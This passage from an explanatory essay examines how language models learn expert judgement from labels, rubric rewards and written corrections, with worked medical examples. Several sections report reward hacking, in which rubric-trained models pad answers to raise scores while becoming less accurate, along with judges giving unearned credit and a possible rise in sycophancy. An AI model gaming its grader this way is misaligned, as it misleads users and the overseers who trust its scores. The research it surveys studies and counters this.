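| All changes except rotating the tasks | 72.2% |
| All changes except the new loss function | 74.6% |
| All changes except the teacher | 72.4% |
| All changes, but without replacing the teacher by better versions | 81.6% |

The trained model made 29.8% fewer mistakes than the best of the other models and cost 13.8 times less to run, so it had learned something from the labels that applied to new documents. It is less certain how much of this was tacit knowledge. Written instructions had already raised the other models' scores by about 25 points, so investors could put much of their judgement into words once they tried. The trained model scored 6.5 points higher than the best instructed model. Without the rotation, the new loss function or the teacher, it would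 have scored lower than that model, so good labels alone were not enough.

The post also gives no accuracy figure for the same training on the contractors' uncorrected labels, so readers cannot tell how many points the investors' corrections added. It omits the number of documents and gives only averages over the six tasks. Three of those tasks are largely about spotting boilerplate, which may need little investment judgement.

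Both companies had reasons to want a good result. Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, the service the researchers used to train the model. Bridgewater says in its own version of the post that it is building an artificial investor to match or exceed its human ones. The team also ran the evaluation itself, as The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out. The researchers argue that newer general models are improving slowly on these tasks, but the example they give is GPT 5.4's small gain over GPT 5.2. Developers have since released stronger models, so the 6.5-point lead may not have lasted.

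An investor can give a verdict of "relevant" in a moment. Full demonstrations take much longer, as *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports from 12 weeks of observing a university team that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team wanted example conversations from the university's teaching consultants, but the consultants grew tired of the repetitive work, and some worried about having their knowledge built into training data. When the team ran short of examples, it used data augmentation, which makes new examples from existing ones. Augmentation can reword what the consultants had said, but it cannot add cases they never considered.

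### When an expert's verdict deserves copying

The investors' opinion was the standard of success in the Bridgewater experiment, and nobody checked whether reading the "relevant" articles led to better investments. This standard is reasonable if the aim is to save investors time, since they know what they want to read. In a later post, Bridgewater (2026) describes training a model to write database queries, again after experts had removed wrong labels. A program can check whether a query returns the right answer, but where no such check exists, a model that copies an expert also copies her mistakes.

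A model that learns from experts' judgements need not copy all their mistakes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, built simple mathematical models of how clinical judges combined evidence. On a diagnostic task, the models were generally more accurate than the judges themselves, even when Goldberg built them from a small set of cases and compared them with the judges on new ones.

The likely explanation is that people are inconsistent. Alur and colleagues mention a study of juvenile courts in Louisiana, where judges gave longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. A model that reads only the case files has no access to the football results, so it averages their effect away, as it did with the slurred speech.

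Suppose the right judgement on a case is f(x) + u, where f(x) depends on the record and u on things the record omits. The expert sees both but adds a random error e, so her judgement is f(x) + u + e. If u and e average to zero whatever the record shows, a model trained on many of her judgements averages them out and learns f(x). The expert is then wrong by e and the model by u, so the model is more accurate if the expert's inconsistency varies more than the effect of the missing information. It will tend to be more accurate than a tired expert who reads the same file, but less accurate than one who has examined the patient.

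Copying removes only the random part of the expert's error. If the expert habitually gives too much weight to a patient's age, f(x) contains that mistake and the model learns it. The success of such models also does not show that they captured anything subtle. Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even simple formulas with weights chosen by intuition predicted numerical outcomes better than clinicians did. Much of the advantage seems to come from applying any sensible rule consistently.

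Whether f(x) itself is worth learning depends on how the expert acquired it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to reconcile research that had mostly studied the failures of intuition with research that had mostly studied its successes. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgement. The environment must be predictable, and the expert must have had the opportunity to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that this learning requires immediate and accurate feedback.

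Neither an expert's confidence nor her length of service is among these conditions. An emergency nurse often finds out within hours whether a patient she worried about got worse. Stock pickers learn under worse conditions. Collins, in *Expertise*, gives chess and poker as environments with many reliable cues and the stock market as one with few, because prices should already reflect public information. Copying an investor's sense of what is worth reading is therefore safer than copying her sense of which shares will rise, even if both come from the same thirty years of experience.

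Where outcomes are available, developers can train a model on them instead of on experts' verdicts, but must then decide how much each type of error matters. A model that copied the emergency doctors would hospitalise 86% of patients with bleeding. A model trained for accuracy alone might resemble the rule that sent home 27% of those who had a bad outcome. The doctors' caution reflects their judgement of how much worse it is to miss a dangerous bleed than to waste a bed, which is part of their expertise.

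### When experts disagree

So far the labels have come from a single expert or from experts who agree. Suppose instead that two investors each label half of the articles, and that one marks every small company's stock market launch as relevant while the other marks none. If the articles are split between them at random, the model learns to give each launch a probability of 0.5, which neither investor would accept as her judgement. The labeller's identity is hidden from the model, as slurred speech was in the referrals. Developers can tell the model who gave each label, then ask it for a particular investor's verdict.

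Disagreement among experts also limits the accuracy a model can reach. If 80% of experts would call a document relevant and 20% would not, a model can agree with a randomly chosen expert on it at most 80% of the time. Bridgewater's post does not report how often two investors agreed, so the model's 84.7% might be close to the highest score possible on such labels, or well below it.

A common way to settle disagreement between experts is to take a majority vote. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, used this method to study five radiologists who had read the same 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. They scored each radiologist against the majority of the other four, so that her own opinion didn't count towards the answer she had to match. But under this method, a radiologist who notices something the others missed is marked wrong. A model trained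 on majority votes would learn to see what most radiologists see, but not what only the best one notices.

Not every disagreement is worth an expert's time, however. Shah and colleagues ask whether a radiologist's opinion would change what is done for the patient. Suppose that treatment is worthwhile only if the probability of disease exceeds 5/6. If a model puts it at 10% and the radiologist's reading raises it to 60%, she has added a great deal of information, but the patient goes untreated either way. The researchers define the value of her opinion as

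V(b′) − r_a · b′,

where b′ is the set of probabilities after her reading, V(b′) is the expected reward of the best action given b′, and r_a · b′ is the expected reward of keeping the action a that the model would have chosen alone. If the best action is still a, the value is zero.

They estimated this value for each radiologist and condition, using a standard X-ray classifier as the model. With a threshold of 1/2, radiologists who added more information about a case tended to improve the decision more (average correlation 0.48). With a threshold of 5/6, this correlation disappeared. In the tenth of cases where the model and radiologist disagreed most, the radiologist's opinion would have left the decision unchanged 97.4% of the time.

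Shah and colleagues studied when to consult an expert about a case, and did not train a model on the answers. Their result is still relevant to Bridgewater's method of sending contested cases to investors, because a large disagreement does not always mean that the expert's answer will matter. Developers with little expert time could first send the cases where a plausible verdict would change the action. Which cases those are would depend on how harmful each kind of error currently is. If a treatment became safer and the threshold for giving it fell from 5/6 to 1/2, the patient at 60% would now receive it, and the radiologist's reading would have determined that decision.

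## Do scores and rubrics written by experts teach their judgement?

A one-word verdict suits a task with only a few possible answers, but a patient's question has many acceptable ones. Developers therefore often show an expert two answers and ask which is better. They can also ask her to write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and have another model score answers against it. An expert who writes a rubric while looking at a particular case may think of exceptions she would have left out of general instructions.

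### How much one comparison tells a model

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) treats a comparison between answers A and B as a variable with two values, 1 if the person prefers B and 0 if she prefers A. It leaves out ties. If she prefers B with probability p, her choice carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. The maximum is 1 bit, when p = 1/2 and nobody could have guessed her choice. If developers could already predict it with 90% confidence, it carries only 0.47 bits.

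A doctor's choice between two referral letters reveals very little about her judgement. Suppose she could have any of 1,000 equally likely reasons for her preference. Each comparison can at best rule out half of the remaining reasons, so developers would need about ten perfectly chosen pairs to find the right one. Real pairs are less informative. For example, if the letters she prefers also tend to be longer, developers can't tell from her choices whether she is responding to their length or to the diabetes drug.

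Developers usually combine many comparisons in a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. A common assumption is that

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(A) − r(B))).

Developers train a reward model to score answers so that the experts' choices between them are as probable as possible, then train the language model to write high-scoring answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that reward models tend to pick up superficial features, such as length and formatting, and need large numbers of comparisons.

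A rating from 1 to 10 could carry up to 3.3 bits. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) notes that a comparison contains less information than a rating, but that some researchers have found comparisons easier and more accurate. An expert might rate an answer 7 on Monday and 5 on Friday, but prefer it to the same alternative on both days.

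### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric tells the model more than a comparison does, because it separates the things that the expert cares about. Each criterion k has a weight w_k. A judge, usually another language model, reads the answer and sets s_k to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and to 0 if it does not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = (w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + … + w_K s_K) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_K).

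Some rubrics also subtract points for things an answer should avoid. Reinforcement learning then favours answers that score above the average for their question. Gunjal and colleagues' model wrote 16 answers per question, and their medical dataset had about 20,000 questions. It isn't practical for doctors to read that many answers, so a model judges them.

Suppose the triage nurse writes three criteria for the note about the grey, sweating bus driver:

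- The answer recommends a heart tracing at once (5 points).
- It explains that people with diabetes can have a heart attack without chest pain (3 points).
- It mentions other possible causes of his indigestion (2 points).

A sound answer that orders the tracing and gives the reason scores 8 out of 10. An answer that lists every possible diagnosis, test and stock precaution meets all three criteria and scores 10. The nurse would think the second answer worse, because the reader has to find the urgent tracing among twenty other suggestions. Training still pushes the model towards the second answer. This is reward hacking, which raises the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

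Adding up points also lets an answer make up for a serious omission. An answer that orders the tracing and does nothing else scores 5, the same as an answer that leaves out the tracing but meets the other two criteria.

### Who writes the rubrics

The best-known rubrics written by experts are those in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models handle health conversations. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 60 countries developed its 48,562 criteria, which cover 5,000 conversations. A typical conversation has 11 criteria.

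Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. On HealthBench's own measure, agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, and a model acting as judge agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians. The physicians who marked the same case all agreed 77.5% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Usually only two physicians had marked a case, and they marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people who said "met" at random that often would agree on about 65% of cases.

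Few of these differences came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in the marks, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the case and how the individual physician saw it. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. Missing information about the patient more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Applying a criterion therefore takes some of the expert's judgement, which the judging model has to supply during training.

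Since physicians' time is expensive, Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI's models write the rubrics, with 7 to 20 criteria per question. They gave the models a reference answer to each question as a substitute for expert guidance. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, after training on such rubrics than after training on a judge's overall ratings. The relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, was up to 7%. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

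| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers, by fine-tuning | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| A judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The models' rubrics worked about as well as the physicians', but only when the models had a good answer to start from. Some of the advantage over fine-tuning may come from the test, which scores answers against the same kind of rubric the model trained on.

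*Baichuan-M2*, a 2025 report from the Chinese company Baichuan, describes a medical model whose developers trained a separate model to write rubrics. Experts first decided what to assess, selected from criteria that a language model proposed, and gave each one they chose a weight from −10 to 10. A language model then expanded these examples into a larger training set. On 100 cases, the trained rubric writer's criteria were 92.7% consistent with those that experts had selected.

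This figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Another model, GPT-4.1, compared the criteria and counted two as consistent if they assessed the same dimension, even if they differed in detail. "Asks about chest pain" and "asks about current medicines" might count as consistent because both assess history-taking, but only the question about medicines would reveal the bus driver's diabetes. The experts had also chosen their criteria from a model's suggestions, so the test could not reveal criteria that no model had suggested.

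Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested in *RubricBench* whether models can find such criteria themselves. They collected 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, in many of which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Models that judged the pairs using their own rubrics picked the better answer about 58% of the time. The researchers report a 27% accuracy gap between these rubrics and human ones, and giving the models more computation did not close it. The models checked explicit instructions well but missed unstated requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. A model can apparently turn a good answer into criteria more easily than it can work out from the question alone what an expert would look for.

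### Higher scores and worse answers

Training on rubrics raises rubric scores, though sometimes not by much. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on instructions with about seven expert-curated criteria each. Its average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 on 81 validation prompts, but they had used the same prompts to choose the best of ten saved versions. When they generated new answers and used a different judge, the gain was only 0.023 and could have been due to chance. The model improved most on criteria about style and format, and still failed to meet some about content and facts.

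Rao and Callison-Burch also used a rubric without changing any weights. A model reviewed ten scientific papers using a one-line instruction, a judge listed the rubric criteria its reviews had failed, and another model rewrote the instruction. The reviews' score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, compared with 0.82 for an instruction that experts had prepared. A second judge scored the rewritten instruction at 0.74 and the experts' at 0.78. Feedback from a rubric can therefore produce instructions about as good as an expert's, at least when judged by the same rubric.

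Answers can also get worse as their scores rise. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics, then asked three leading models to compare its answers with those it gave before training. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred its earlier answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

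Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the contents of the rubrics were responsible. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for being correct or leaving something out. An expert can list the facts an answer should contain, but an answer can be misleading, bloated or slightly false in too many ways to list.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds another cause in how developers add up the points. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage, the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. They also measured appropriateness, the score on separate criteria that groups of physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The researchers kept the physicians' criteria out of training. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.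 When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The researchers measured the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers and rescoring them. Naming an extra item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, a smaller change than a harmless paraphrase caused. A reminder to drink water can raise the reward as much as a correct decision about urgency, and is far easier for the model to produce.

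A lenient or careless judge makes these problems worse. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether this depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines vary between regions, but the judge still awards the points, which Fan and Yoon call "vacuous credit". To measure this, they took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and deleted everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still awarded the points in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

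### What the remedies change

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a remedy, ProRubric, that changes how the points add up. Before training, a model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out dangerous causes and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points.

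In the bus driver's case, the tracing and its explanation could form a group worth 8 points, with a clause that cancels those points if the tracing is hard to find. The sound answer would still score 8. The answer that lists everything would fall from 10 to 2, and the answer that omits the tracing would fall from 5 to 2.

Grouping also means that learning the easy part of a task earns fewer points while the model rarely does the hard part. Suppose the model orders the tracing with probability p_1 and gives the explanation with probability p_2, independently of each other. On average, the two criteria contribute 5p_1 + 3p_2 points under a simple sum and 8p_1p_2 points as a group. If the model orders the tracing only 20% of the time, raising p_2 from 0.5 to 1 gains 1.5 points under the sum but 0.8 in the group.

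| Training of the small medical model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Simple weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Simple weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, judge gives one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shortening the answers hardly helped, but grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. Asking the judge for one overall score worked as well as ProRubric, so the improvement seems to come from not letting any criterion earn points on its own. All the trained models in the table still gave less appropriate answers than the untrained one. ProRubric adds up the points from different groups, so extra material can still raise the score, and the model trained with it gave answers about three times as long as the untrained model's.

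Fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset did better than any of these rewards, scoring 66.3 for appropriateness, although it lowered the model's scores on medical and science exams. Gunjal and colleagues had found fine-tuning worse than rubrics, so which method does better probably depends on the example answers and on how researchers measure success. The effect of rubrics also varies by field. The simple sum lowered appropriateness in medicine, science and everyday dialogue but raised it in creative writing, and the researchers could not explain why. A language model, rather than physicians, assigned the medical scores by applying the physicians' criteria.

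*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, also limits how much easy points can make up for missed ones. Each case has 30 criteria, and an answer that meets too few of them gets no credit. Physicians helped set the threshold.

Fan and Yoon changed how answers are judged instead. Their judge gives each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether evidence supports that content. Only the lowest score counts. During training, their method also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model keeps failing, and it rewords unclear criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location".

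This raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test on medical research abstracts, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over the same training with a fixed rubric and judge. On the hardest part of HealthBench, the gain was 2.5 to 3.2 points. But three other training algorithms also did much better than the standard one on PubMedQA, and this method beat the best of them by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Fan and Yoon ran each training once, so differences this small could be due to chance. When they retrained a model from the start with the finished rubric, its HealthBench score rose only from 8.8 to 9.0, compared with 13.0 for the full method. Most of the benefit seems to have come from adjusting the rubric to the model's current mistakes, which isn't possible with criteria written in advance.

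In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the same criteria but ignored a random 30–50% of them at each training step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. Without this change, the training judge's score for a medical model climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Late in training, the stronger judge's score was up to 3 points higher with the method on medical questions and up to 7 points higher on research questions. The method barely changed the peak scores and mainly slowed the decline afterwards, much of which developers could also avoid if they knew when to stop training.

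Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to find that moment. They put the rubric in the model's context, let the model write answers, and compute how probable each answer would be with and without the rubric. The difference, averaged over answers, is

Δ = average(log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it).

The closer Δ is to zero, the more similarly the model behaves with and without the rubric. Working without a reminder is one mark of internalisation. In four training runs, Δ rose and fell closely with the scores of a panel of strong judges (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). When the training judge was weak, Δ stopped improving midway, although the training reward kept rising. But Δ only measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, not whether it has learned what the expert left out.

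Other methods try to repair those omissions before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026) rewrites faulty criteria, and *Rubricon* (2026) fills gaps and removes misleading criteria. *Rubricon* still recommends that human experts always review the result, because quality in such fields depends on "expert taste".

### Teaching judgement, or only what an expert could list?

Rubrics let a few experts influence a great deal of training, because a physician can write a criterion once and a model can use it to grade hundreds of thousands of answers. The model trained on those grades no longer needs the rubric in its context and can answer questions it has not seen. Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that models can learn more from criteria than from copying experts' answers, perhaps because criteria separate what matters in an answer from its wording.

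The failures suggest that models learn little beyond the list. A model that adds stock precautions to every reply has not learned when they apply, much like the model that ordered a heart tracing for every patient. It may also have learned what its grader likes instead of what the expert values.

However, these failures do not show that the missing knowledge was tacit. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, physicians wrote the criteria that exposed the problem. They could state that a referral must not get lost in a long text, but the training rubrics gave this too little weight. Similarly, regrouping criteria would not have helped if the whole problem had been knowledge that nobody could express. Better rubrics could presumably prevent many of these failures, although experts would have to find the omissions one by one.

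Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tested more directly how much of people's judgement a list of criteria can capture. They collected 317 million human judgements, including prizes, editors' decisions and readers' votes, on 2.8 million texts. They compared models that predicted these judgements from explicit criteria with models that could also learn directly from the texts and judgements. They used four methods to find criteria and estimated how much any undiscovered ones would add. They concluded that criteria can express at least 85% of people's shared preferences in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review.

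Experts' selections, such as prizes, were easier to express as criteria than readers' votes, which is encouraging for rubrics. But language models found these criteria by analysing large numbers of judgements, and an expert writing from memory might list far fewer criteria. Spangher and colleagues say they have ruled out several explanations for the remaining preference other than tacit knowledge, but they don't claim that it is tacit knowledge. Their data cover no decisions about patients or investments, and predicting which text people will prefer is easier than writing a good one.

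They also found that the more a model emphasised the stated criteria, the more of the unstated preference it lost, while the reverse did not happen. A rubric can therefore do harm even when all its criteria are correct. Developers who use one could also ask experts which of two whole answers they prefer, without showing them the rubric. Each choice gives at most one bit of information, but it can reflect something the expert never thought to list.

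## Can an expert's written corrections change a model lastingly?

An expert can usually convey more about a bad answer in a written correction than in a score. If a model suggests an antacid for the grey, sweating bus driver, the triage nurse might write: "He takes metformin, so he is diabetic. Get a heart tracing first." She can write this after seeing the answer, whereas instructions or a rubric would require her to foresee the case. Her correction also includes the reason, which a bare verdict leaves out.

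In an ordinary conversation, her correction is only part of the model's context. The model may give the right advice for the rest of that conversation, but it will suggest the antacid again to the next nurse who describes such a patient. To make the correction last, developers can train it into the weights, or store it outside the model and supply it again whenever it applies.

### Training a model to match its corrected self

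Distillation usually needs a teacher that is better than the student. In self-distillation both are the same model, and the teacher's only advantage is that it has the correction in its context. Training on the nurse's remark takes four steps:

1. The model reads the patient's note, x, and writes an answer, y.
2. The nurse writes a correction, f.
3. The model reads the note again with the correction in its context, and answers again. In this role it is the teacher.
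4. Training adjusts the weights so that the model without the correction, the student, comes closer to the teacher's probabilities.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, shorten the third step. Their teacher does not write a new answer, but goes through the student's answer word by word and computes how probable each possible next word would be given the correction. Training then minimises

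L(θ) = Σ_t KL(p_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p_θ(· | x, f, y_<t)),

where y_<t is the answer up to word t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_i P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i)).

It is zero when the two sets are identical. Each training step treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, because otherwise the model could also lower the loss by learning to ignore the correction.

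Suppose that only two answers are possible, the heart tracing and the antacid. The model gives the tracing a probability of 0.8 with the correction and 0.1 without it. Then

KL(teacher ‖ student) = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36 nats.

A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. If training raises the student's probability to 0.5, the divergence falls to 0.19 nats. At 0.8 it is zero, and the student recommends the tracing as often as it would if it had just read the nurse's remark. Hübotter and colleagues put the student first in their formula, which gives 1.15 nats before training in this example. Both versions are zero at the same probability, but the student can change in different ways before reaching it.

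The loss compares probabilities at every word, so it changes an answer mainly where the correction matters. In one example, the researchers asked a model for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, then gave the feedback "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities differed from the student's mainly at the end of the range. Standard reinforcement learning would have made every word of the answer less likely, including the words that were fine.

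### What the loss leaves open

This loss does not depend on whether the correction is right, so if the nurse had misread the chart, training would teach the student her mistake just as efficiently. The student also learns how the model interprets the correction, including the 0.2 probability that the model still gives to the antacid.

The loss is computed only on the bus driver's note. The model uses the same weights for every patient, so training on that note also changes its answers about others, but the loss does not determine how. The model might now order a tracing for any older diabetic with indigestion, as the nurse intended. It might instead order one for anybody with indigestion, or only for bus drivers on metformin. All three rules could give the same loss on this note. To distinguish them, developers need corrected cases where the nurse's rule does not apply, and held-out cases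 to test on.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which small models train on verified corrections and then answer different questions without help. Suitable corrections were fairly scarce. Of 499 candidates for one model, a stronger model judged 80 invalid and another 36 dependent on help the smaller model would not have. After keeping one correction per question, the researchers had 100 for training and 25 for testing. They call even this set-up favourable, because not every mistake has such a tidy correction.

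Experts' corrections can also depend on hidden information, like the slurred speech behind the referral letters. If the nurse writes "he looked grey to me" about a note that doesn't mention the patient's colour, the teacher can use her remark, but the student has nothing in the note to connect it with.

### Corrections written by programs

Hübotter and colleagues tested their method mostly on programming, where a computer can generate the feedback. The model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 131 contest problems. Its teacher was given error messages, failed tests and any correct solution the model had found. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for reinforcement learning that used only scores. However, the researchers apparently trained and tested the model on the same problems, holding back only some of the tests its programs had to pass, so the result is little evidence of how well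 the method works on new problems.

On held-out questions in science and tool use, the method averaged 70.2% and reinforcement learning 66.6%. But nobody wrote feedback in these experiments; the teacher instead received one of the model's own correct answers to the same question.

The method depends on how well the model uses a correction in its context. It clearly beat reinforcement learning with the larger models tested and slightly beat it with smaller ones, but did worse with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The teacher also has to change slowly. When it changed as fast as the student, accuracy reached only 36.1% before training broke down, compared with 48.8% with a fixed teacher and 50.6% with one kept close to its starting point.

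The model largely kept its earlier skills after training. Its average on four other benchmarks fell from 43.5 to 42.4, slightly less than with reinforcement learning. A separate test is needed to show whether the model would retain what it newly learned after later training on other subjects, which is one mark of internalisation.

A further experiment compared training a model on feedback with keeping the feedback in its context. The researchers chose nine problems that the model almost never solved and let it attempt each one up to 2,750 times. It found a solution in 53.2% of cases when it trained on the feedback after every batch of attempts, but in only 35.6% when the feedback stayed in the context, which was worse than starting afresh each time (41.5%). One likely reason is that the context filled up, so the oldest feedback had to be dropped. Few experts will write hundreds of corrections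 to one answer, but the result suggests that a model's weights can absorb more corrections than its context can hold.

### Corrections written by other models

In Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, the critic is a large model, Qwen3-235B, and the student is the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The teacher writes a complete second answer after reading the critique, and the student learns to give such answers at the first attempt. Each second answer counts in training with the weight

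A = R(second answer) − average R(first attempts),

where R is the score. If 10% of first attempts are right, a correct second answer has a weight of 0.9 and a wrong one −0.1. The comparison with first attempts matters. If the researchers had compared second answers only with each other, a critique good enough to make them all correct would have given them all a weight of zero, and the student would have learned nothing from it.

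The score also gives some protection against misleading critiques, because a wrong second answer scores poorly. But this requires a way to score answers as well as a critique. A program can check answers to a logic puzzle, while for stories the researchers needed another model as judge, with the weaknesses that such judges showed on rubrics.

Song and colleagues tested first attempts, with no critique in the context. The writing scores are out of 10, and the other scores are proportions correct.

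| Test | Before training | Trained on scores | Trained on conversations with critiques | Self-distillation | Predicting the critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
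| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on conversations with critiques taught the model to use a critique, but it improved first attempts little more than training on scores did, except on Binary Matrix. Self-distillation helped everywhere, with large gains on puzzles and stories, where the training and test tasks were much alike. The gains were small in mathematics, and smaller on varied writing than on the stories the model had trained on. Self-distillation worked less well when the researchers replaced the critiques with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered.

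The last column of the table shows a second method, in which the model also learns to predict the critic's response to an answer, through the added loss −log p_θ(c | x, y), where c is the critique. A model trained this way can criticise its own drafts. This is attractive for tacit knowledge, because an expert may object to a draft long before she could describe a good one. But the critic in this study was a model that could put all its objections into words.

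Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the same idea in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026). Their teacher was again a model, but this one had the correct solution in its context and was instructed to give hints without revealing it. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematical conversations with this teacher, then tested it with hints on other subjects. Its average score across three tests rose from 31.9 to 38.9, mostly because its score on linguistic puzzles rose from 42 to 56. Another model, which had also learned to predict the hints, could act as its own teacher and did better this way than with hints from a teacher that had the solution.

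The lasting change in this study is mainly that the model gets better at using corrections. Such a model would respond better to the nurse's remark but would still need to be given it. Klissarov and colleagues say they have not yet found a way to make what a model learns in conversation permanent. They also ask whether the training might encourage sycophancy, since a model that accepts corrections more readily may also accept wrong ones.

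### When a better teacher makes the student worse

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that moving the student towards the corrected model can do harm even when the corrected model gives better answers on average. Suppose a model can send the bus driver for a tracing now (worth 1), tell him to see a doctor tomorrow (worth 0.5) or suggest an antacid (worth 0), and it only half understands the nurse's correction. The table shows this invented case and the effect of one small step of an idealised form of training.

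| | Tracing now | Doctor tomorrow | Antacid | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.25 |
| Teacher | 40% | 1% | 59% | 0.41 |
| Student after a step that reduces KL(student ‖ teacher) | 12% | 23% | 65% | 0.24 |
| Student after a step that reduces KL(teacher ‖ student) | 13% | 27% | 60% | 0.27 |

The student recommends "doctor tomorrow" far more often than the teacher does. Hübotter and colleagues' version of the divergence sharply reduces the probability of this answer and shifts most of the lost probability to the antacid. The other version moves the student's probabilities directly towards the teacher's. Both versions would end at 0.41 if training continued until the student matched the teacher, so the risk is that training stops early or the teacher keeps changing.

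Agrawal and colleagues use a loss equivalent to the second version, and also give earlier words credit or blame for disagreements that appear later in the answer. Their method scored 48.2% on the programming problems and 76.1% on science questions, compared with 46.7% and 73.0% for the method of Hübotter and colleagues. They also trained models on 738 mathematics problems so hard that a small model had failed each one 512 times. Reinforcement learning on scores did not improve the models, because every attempt scored zero. Fine-tuning on the reference solutions made the models worse on most tests, but distilling from a teacher model that was given those solutions made them better.

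The feedback in these experiments consisted of the model's own correct answers, program output, and reference solutions. No human expert gave corrections, but one could, because the method needs only examples of what the teacher would write next, not the teacher's probabilities. It builds on DAgger, an older method in which the expert responds to the learner's own actions, as Ortega and colleagues proposed. However, a long answer contains hundreds of points at which the expert could be asked what to write next.

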